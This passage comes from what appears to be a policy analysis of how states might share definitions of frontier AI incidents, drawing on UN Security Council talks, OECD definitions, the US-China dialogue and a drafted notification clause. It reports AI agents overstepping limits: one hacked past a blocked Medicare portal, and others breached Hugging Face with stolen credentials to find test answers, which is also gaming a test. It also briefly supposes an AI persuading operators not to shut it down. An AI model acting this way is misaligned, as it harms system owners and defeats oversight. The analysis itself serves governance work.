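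The closest Russian text on the subject is the voluntary AI ethics code that companies and government bodies launched in 2021. It recommends that developers cooperate to identify the threats of general or "strong" AI, including AI that repeatedly improves itself, and that the use of such technology be under state control. The Russian word *kontrol'* (контроль) often means checking or supervision, so this could refer to inspections or to something closer to command. Russia has also maintained in UN talks on autonomous weapons that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

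The EU code's wording avoids most of these problems. It defines the danger as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An engineer can test parts of this by, for example, giving an agent a task and then ordering it to stop. But the published model in the dissidents' case would still be a problem for this definition, because its developer can no longer shut down every copy, even though each copy obeys the person running it. An international definition would need to refer to the particular system that is acting and to the people entitled to operate it. Negotiators would then be debating the right question, which is who those people are, though they may take some time to agree.

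### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France, as president of the Security Council, convened ministers for a briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the Council should address the subject because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and the Secretary-General had just named "runaway AI" as an existential threat.

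Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked the meeting for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. He named three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. The third is closer to what China and many developing countries say about dominance, although Bengio's concern could apply equally to a company or a state.

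Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for ways to check that states keep their commitments, common standards for testing models, and a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that matter to global security. Sam Altman of OpenAI likewise called for incidents to be reported and classified quickly and accurately. He also proposed secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share newly found weaknesses.

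A simple ban like the one Amodei described would add little, because states have already outlawed the weapons, however they are developed. It would add more if it required governments to have models tested for such abilities before release. Testing is also what makes his second proposal difficult, since a country that checks another's models may learn how they work.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been attacked by AI agents in July, wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents do. These records would give investigators much better evidence than a company's own summary of an incident, but they could contain customers' data and instructions for repeating an attack. Delangue thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He also warned against basing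 decisions on science-fiction imagery.

All four speakers were experts or executives, so their agreement on reporting incidents is not an agreement between states. Executives also have a commercial interest in standards that their own companies can meet. The governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and NYU's Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions as opposite. Yeni Şafak reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said a few days later that the UN should have a central role. The two governments disagree about who should run the system, but they could still call the same event an incident.

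### Incidents and hazards

The common definition that Bengio asked for already partly exists. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard. Its 38 members include the United States, Japan and most of the larger European economies.

An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

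- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. It therefore counts a near miss as a hazard, while other organisations would call it an incident. The OECD calls a graver incident, such as one that causes a death, a "serious AI incident". It uses "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a society so badly that it may be unable to cope.

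An AI agent might break into a foreign hospital's network, reach the controls of the oxygen supply and leave without changing anything. The event is an incident if the agent read patients' records on the way, because that may have violated privacy law, but probably only a hazard if it read nothing. This difference would seem almost irrelevant to the hospital's government in the first hour, when officials know only that someone reached the oxygen controls. A duty to notify other states should therefore cover serious hazards as well as incidents, just as the nuclear accident convention applies when a release is only likely.

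The OECD's definitions would need other changes too. They don't require the harm to cross a border, which is sensible for a database, but reports of domestic accidents would overwhelm an emergency channel. "Harm to communities" is vague enough for a government to apply it to political messages it dislikes. China and Russia are not OECD members and had no vote on the wording. They could accept the distinction between harm that has happened and harm that nearly happened without adopting the text, and Chinese officials may have to settle that distinction with the Americans.

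### The China-US dialogue

The September agreement between Trump and Xi set up talks about the risks and benefits of AI, in addition to the channel for incidents described earlier. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry calls them the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times, and Guo has spoken of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

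Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed people in nearly every field. If officials read "SI incident" literally, it would not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a power grid. The Americans presumably don't intend such a narrow reading, since Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI generally, but a written definition would be safer.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly defined the incidents their AI channel would cover. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what information each side would share, or when the channel would start. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about "serious incidents". Taiwan's United Daily News uses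 a Chinese phrase meaning major emergencies. Both descriptions exclude minor events, but neither specifies what makes an event major. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so officials may have to decide within minutes whether to report an unexplained intrusion through the AI channel or the military one.

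The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, five days before the announcement, and said their discussions had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI part of that round the first dialogue on the subject under the countries' trade consultations, Yicai (2026) reports. American and Chinese officials had held an earlier AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Adding AI to the trade talks meant that senior officials who already knew each other would discuss it, but it also put economic officials in charge of a channel that may have to deal with malware or pathogens.

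Bessent's list of possible subjects included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. That covers three of the four frontier risks and leaves out manipulation. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian expected the November talks to start by classifying risks. Officials would have to decide what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

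The commentary mentions deepfakes and public trust only afterwards, as a reason to involve more countries. The commentary isn't an official agenda, although the account is reportedly based in part on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Still, both descriptions begin with dangers that people could recognise without judging whether a political message is true. California state senator Jerry McNerney, quoted in the account, thinks his state could try out cooperation before Washington does. California's definition of catastrophic risk would give this a starting point that the federal government lacks.

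Testing is another possible area of agreement. Bessent expected the countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Governments could agree on some tests without first agreeing on every harm.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their governments described the result differently. Bessent announced an unwritten understanding that would bar military AI from acting on its own in "major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Chinese foreign ministry referred more generally to preventing AI safety risks and keeping the technology under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě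 a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment that is much easier to apply.

Centrum.cz asks what would count as enough human involvement. An officer might approve a whole operation and let software choose each target, or might have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The machine would then effectively make decisions that a person formally controlled.

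United Daily News reports that the two governments planned the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether officials met then, or whether they have agreed on what an incident is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A list of events that each side would want to hear about from the other would be a much more modest request.

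## Do these disagreements block shared definitions for frontier AI?

Governments that cannot agree on whether a false report is a crime may seem unlikely to agree on what counts as an AI catastrophe. The argument that their disagreements rule out shared definitions for frontier AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agreement on AI risks needs a shared definition of the harm it addresses.
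2. States bring their positions on content and sovereignty into talks about AI.
3. The risks of frontier AI cannot be separated from content and sovereignty.
4. Therefore no shared definition, and so no agreement, is available.

The conclusion does follow, so anyone who rejects it has to show that one of the premises is false.

### Treaties without a general definition

Terrorism is the best-known harm that states have not agreed how to define. India proposed a comprehensive convention in 1996, and a UN committee has negotiated a draft since 2000 without finishing it. Governments disagree about whether to exempt armed struggle against foreign occupation, and whether to cover the acts of a state's own armed forces. Yet they have concluded more than a dozen "sectoral" treaties on particular acts, including hijacking in 1970, hostage-taking in 1979 and bombings in 1997.

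The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings makes it an offence to place or detonate a lethal device in a public place, government building, transport system or infrastructure facility, with the intent to kill, seriously injure or cause very costly destruction. Although the title includes the word "terrorist", a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the bomber was a terrorist. Another article excludes the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict. Pakistan revived an old dispute in 2002 when it joined with a declaration that the convention did not apply to armed struggle for self-determination. Several governments objected, but the convention has continued to work between the other parties.

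The sectoral treaties are strong evidence that an agreement does not need a general definition of harm, but they differ from the AI case in two ways. They require states to prosecute or extradite a person, but an AI agent may break into a hospital's network without anyone deciding that it should. They also mostly followed attacks that had already happened, whereas some frontier risks have no past case that negotiators could use to define the elements of an offence.

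The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses a general definition based on purpose. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, can be used to purify drinking water or to kill people. The definition also covers newly invented nerve agents. The convention does list specific chemicals, but only to determine what companies must declare and what inspectors may check.

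Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which shows that rivals can share an open-ended definition for a technology with peaceful uses. The convention permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement, but the parties left unsettled whether that includes spraying anaesthetic drugs. In 2002, Russian forces used an anaesthetic gas to end a theatre siege in Moscow, killing more than 100 hostages. The parties did not decide until 2021, by a vote, that spraying such drugs is not legitimate law enforcement.

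A definition based on purpose would work less well for AI than for chemicals. An inspector can question a chemical's purpose when the quantity is suspicious, such as 50 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient at a small paint factory, but an AI model has no comparable quantity. The same model can help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen, and its developer may never know who is doing which. The definition could still apply to people, such as a user who asks for help with a weapon, but it would seldom determine whether a company may release a model.

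Some agreements would not need a definition of harm to operate, but states may need one later to decide when to relax the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Inspectors could check compliance with the cap even if one party feared engineered pandemics and another feared unemployment. Before raising the cap, however, the parties would have to judge whether AI had become safe enough, and Finke argues that an accurate test of this requires them to agree on why they limited it. He recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits.

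### What states bring to AI talks

The second premise is largely true. At the Security Council's September 2026 meeting on frontier AI, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked what he called a "quest for digital hegemony" by certain major powers. He also told technology companies to counter misinformation and hate speech, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

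The United States has its own position on content. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, it warned against using the technology to censor or repress people, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes the Trump administration's complaint, in its AI Action Plan, that international efforts often promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values".

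But a government can raise a subject in a speech without insisting on it in every text. The Hanoi Convention went ahead without the content offences that Russia and China wanted, although both are now trying to add some by protocol. Other measures under discussion don't require agreement about misinformation. Fu also asked for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation in the same Council meeting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Straits Times reports that American and Chinese officials discussed notices of AI incidents "that rise to a national security level" before the September summit.

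The forum probably matters too. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. A Chinese diplomat there is also speaking to developing countries that want access to AI, while an official discussing an intrusion with an American counterpart has no such audience. Defenders of the blocking argument can fairly reply that states expect something in return for concessions on content. China might leave misinformation out of a text and ask for looser chip controls, which would be harder for Washington to grant.

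### Persuasion and hacking

The third premise is false for biological weapons, since a disease kills people regardless of what they believe. But persuasion and offensive cyber capability are harder to separate from content.

Researchers can measure an AI system's persuasiveness without judging what it says. They ask volunteers for their opinions, let them talk to the system, and ask again. A Chinese and an American laboratory could run the same trial and get similar results. But the trial measures only how much opinions change, and a system that persuades smokers to quit uses much the same ability as one that persuades voters to stay at home. Negotiators would need a view about what voters should be free to hear and believe before they could call the second change a harm.

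States could define some harms from AI persuasion by what the persuaded person does. If a chatbot talks an engineer into giving away her password, the harm is the intrusion that follows. If it talks a laboratory worker into mailing a dangerous sample to a stranger, the harm is the release. In both cases the definition need not cover the conversation. This approach doesn't work for mass political persuasion, where the only result is that people vote, protest or think differently, so the disagreements do block a shared definition there.

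Disagreement over political persuasion is the best argument that states can't agree on shared definitions for frontier AI, because persuasion may be one of the gravest risks. A system that could reliably swing elections might help a party or a company take lasting control of a country without a cyberattack. An AI system might also persuade its operators not to shut it down. An agreement that leaves out persuasion would have a serious gap, but it could still cover harms involving pathogens and power grids.

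Much of offensive cyber capability consists of information, although it looks purely technical. Attackers can use a description of a flaw in a power company's software to break in, but defenders need the same description to fix it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When its staff gave the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council this model had fewer restrictions. A treaty that treated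 such information as harmful in itself would also restrict speech and hinder defenders.

Security and content issues also overlap when people use AI to evade censorship. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an agent that had entered a government website "found a way around those blocks". Someone in a censored country who reads a foreign newspaper through an AI-written program also gets around blocks. Negotiators can distinguish the two by asking whether the AI system entered or altered a computer without permission from the people who run it. The agent got into the Australian portal after being refused access, whereas the newspaper's publisher wants people to read it. This test is close to the illegal access offence that both cybercrime treaties already contain. A government that considers its firewall part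 of national security might find the test too narrow, but the test would still cover attacks on that government's own power stations.

### Ways to draft around disagreement

Negotiators can write a rule in several ways even when they disagree about the principle behind it. The simplest is a closed list, such as the eleven offences in the Hanoi Convention. States only have to agree on each item, and a court can't add others. But a list goes out of date, and governments tend to trade items, accepting another government's dubious entry to get their own included.

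An annex makes a list easier to update. After a nerve agent of the Novichok type poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added such agents to its lists the next year, with Russia's agreement. States can also use an annex to take on different duties. The 1999 convention on terrorist financing lists nine earlier treaties in its annex, and a government that has not joined one of them may exclude that treaty. However, members then no longer share exactly the same duties, and the dispute over definitions may move to the annex, which fewer people follow.

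A severity threshold, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money or hours of service failure, excludes minor events from a definition. Thresholds are crude, and officials often can't tell in the first hours whether an event has crossed one. They also work badly for gradual harm. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, separates risks with identifiable victims and quick effects from those that spread slowly through whole societies, and finds that insurance and compensation handle the slow-spreading kind much less well.

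Some thresholds measure training computation rather than harm. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments adopted this proxy, commonly set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. A regulator can measure computation before anyone is hurt. But a smaller model with better training may be more dangerous than a larger one, so the proxy needs regular revision.

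States can reach agreement by excluding the subjects on which talks would otherwise fail. Leaving out armed forces made the bombings convention possible, and the Council of Europe likewise left national defence out of its AI convention. But the excluded activities may be the most dangerous ones. An exclusion for "national security" is also wider than it looks if each government decides for itself when it applies.

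Finally, a trigger can require an event without requiring fault, as in the nuclear accident convention, so officials can issue a warning before anyone knows who was responsible. Tran describes a related rule in nuclear liability law, under which a plant's operator pays for damage even if it was not careless. A duty to notify is much easier for governments to accept than a duty to pay, but it gives victims only information, and governments may still fear that others will treat a notice as an admission of fault.

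### A clause on serious AI incidents

An illustrative clause might combine all five techniques:

> **Notification of serious AI incidents**
>
> 1. Each Party shall require operators of AI systems in its territory to report an event to it within 24 hours of discovering that an AI system has:
>
>    (a) entered or altered, without permission, a computer system in another State that belongs to a public authority or runs a service listed in the Annex; or
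>
>    (b) caused death, serious injury or the failure of a listed service in another State, or created a continuing danger of doing so.
>
> 2. The Party shall notify the other State within 48 hours of receiving the report, whether or not anyone intended the event or was at fault.
>
> 3. An event does not fall under paragraph 1 merely because people believed what an AI system produced.
>
> 4. This article does not apply to the activities of armed forces or intelligence services.
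>
> *Annex: electricity, water, transport, hospitals, payments, telecommunications.*

On 18 June 2026, an agent from the American company OpenAI was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent hacked the portal. It read public and non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Neither the Australian government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

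The low impact doesn't matter under paragraph 1(a), because the portal belongs to a public authority. OpenAI would have to report to the US government, which would have to report to the Australian government. The agent had also visited three other Australian sites, but Marles said it had apparently read only public information there, so those visits would not count.

OpenAI says it became aware of the problem in August, but it told Australia only on 10 September, through a public e-mail inbox, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). Under the clause, Australia would have heard within three days of the discovery. The clause could not have shortened the weeks before that, when the company had not noticed the problem.

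If the clause had contained only paragraph 1(b), which has a severity threshold, Australia would have had no right to be told about the Medicare intrusion. Yet even a minor incident can be a useful warning. Three weeks after the intrusion, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

The attack on Hugging Face was much more extensive. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI says its models were taking a test called ExploitGym, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to look for them. The models reached an internal database, production systems and some source code, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

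Still, the clause might not apply. Xinhua describes Hugging Face as an American company, so unless the servers were in another country, American agents had attacked an American target. The annex also doesn't list platforms for sharing AI models. Paragraph 1(b) would best support a duty, because people all over the world download software from Hugging Face, and an altered package could have reached a foreign hospital. On 16 July the company announced that it had checked its published packages and found them clean, so the danger was probably over. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

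Negotiators could add platforms that distribute software to the annex, and require any government that learns of an attack to issue a warning, even if it does not yet know whose agents are responsible. Under those rules, the United States could have acted on Hugging Face's own report to law enforcement. But it might have had to notify almost every country, since the platform has users in almost all of them. Paragraph 2 would matter because Delangue said there was "no malicious intent". Unlike a prosecutor, the official sending the warning would not have to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

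The third event is the faked election confession video from earlier sections. Someone in one country makes it with an AI video program, millions of people in another country watch it, and thousands protest peacefully. Nobody has to report anything, because nobody entered a computer without permission and paragraph 3 excludes effects that result from people believing what they see or hear. A real drawback of this exclusion is that it would also cover a fake evacuation order that led to a fatal crowd crush.

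### Adding "harm to social stability"

A government that found the treatment of the video unacceptable might propose adding "harm to social stability" to the list in paragraph 1(b). Negotiators would then have to delete paragraph 3, because it would otherwise cancel most of the addition. The rest of the text could stay the same, but the duties would change considerably.

| Event | Who must report under the clause | Who must report after the addition |
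|---|---|---|
| Access to the Medicare portal | OpenAI to the United States, which notifies Australia | The same |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Probably nobody, unless the attack reached or endangered listed systems abroad | OpenAI to the United States, which notifies any state where the attack harmed or threatened social stability |
| Viral synthetic video | Nobody | The operator of the video program to its own government, which notifies the state where people are protesting |

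The video company would have the hardest new duty. To report within 24 hours, it would have to watch what its customers make and judge the political effect in countries it may know little about. Its own government would then receive reports about lawful speech and pass them to a foreign government. American courts would probably find much of this unconstitutional.

The added words don't require the video to be false. If an exiled journalist uses AI to translate genuine documents about corruption, and the translation sets off protests at home, the same duty to notify could apply. A useful notice would have to describe the event and its source, so a system meant to warn states about dangerous AI could help a government find its critics. The notified state would also likely judge for itself whether its stability had suffered.

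Beijing would also have to tell Washington when someone in China used AI to make a video that inflamed an American election, which it might not welcome. During any major election, officials receiving notices might have to sort through thousands of videos and could miss a report about a power grid. Negotiators who want to acknowledge concerns about social stability could mention them in the preamble, where they would create no duty.

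Australia has begun to consider a narrower national rule. Its government accepted the 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* describe as an "AI-driven cyber incident". The third recommendation concerns reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This wording is broader than the clause above in one respect, because misaligned behaviour could include an agent disobeying its developer inside a laboratory, but it does not refer to public opinion.

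News reports disagree about whether Australia has committed to mandatory reporting. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that reporting will be mandatory, while EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations only ask officials to consider requiring it and set no start date. The EconoTimes account is closer to the text of the recommendation, although Albanese called the reporting mandatory.

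### Rivalry, verification and refusal of control

A rival explanation is that governments would refuse to bind themselves even with a perfect definition, because they compete with one another, cannot check one another's promises, or reject international control.

American statements support this explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September 2026, he told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He also argued there that sovereign nations, companies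 and free people would secure a prosperous future and a "global regulator" would not (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

Agreeing on what an AI incident is would not resolve any of these objections. The complaint about "cultural agendas" concerns content, but the Action Plan also objects to burdensome regulation and Chinese influence.

Governments' positions at the Council also suggest that definitions are not the main obstacle. If they were, one would expect France to be closer to the United States than to China on this question. France and China disagree sharply about online speech, yet Hürriyet Daily News reports that France asked for an international framework to regulate AI and China asked for stronger regulatory frameworks. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as not opposed to international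 oversight within a UN framework. More than 20 countries, including Australia, have signed a statement in favour of global AI standards and human control.

Washington's refusal is not total, though. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts Trump's public rejection of such measures with his government's talks with Beijing. A promise to exchange warnings creates no regulator, so an administration that would never accept inspections by a UN agency might still accept a clause like the one above.

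A shared definition is not enough if states cannot verify compliance, as the history of biological weapons shows. The 1972 convention has a widely shared definition based on purpose, like the one for chemical weapons. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

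Finke finds a conflict between accuracy and verification in agreements to limit AI. The right question is whether safety research has made AI less dangerous, but rivals may never agree on the answer, whereas everyone can see when a fixed limit expires. Belfield is more hopeful about checking computing power. He points out that only one to three companies control many steps in AI chip production, whereas the goods subject to nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. His proposal depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous data centres, and he acknowledges that better algorithms could weaken it.

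Belfield would also deny advanced chips to countries that stay outside the system. China already calls American chip controls an abuse of dominance, so this method of verification would revive the sovereignty dispute that a narrow definition was meant to avoid. To that extent, the blocking argument is right that the subjects are connected, though by enforcement rather than by the description of the harm.

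Even friendly governments would struggle to fulfil a duty to notify if their own companies told them nothing. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies sets no deadlines for reports and does not require companies to send them to regulators. The main federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has broad powers over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies. Diplomatic drafting would not solve these domestic problems of law and funding.

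Rivalry also discourages frank reporting. Telling Beijing that an American agent has escaped also reveals something about what the agent can do, and perhaps about the flaw it used. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American official might hesitate to share that information. A Chinese official might doubt that the report was complete. Tran thinks rivalry makes a shared liability system unlikely, but that a sudden crisis may briefly make cooperation look better than acting alone.

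Rivalry, the difficulty of verification and the American refusal explain more of the present deadlock than definitions do, but definitions affect how hard those obstacles are to overcome. It is easier to check a server's records for traces of an intrusion than to establish whether a society has become less stable, which no record will show. A broad definition also gives a government that dislikes international control a respectable reason to refuse.

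Even the narrow channel between Washington and Beijing will need more than a definition of "serious incident". As of mid-November, the two governments had still not said publicly what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).
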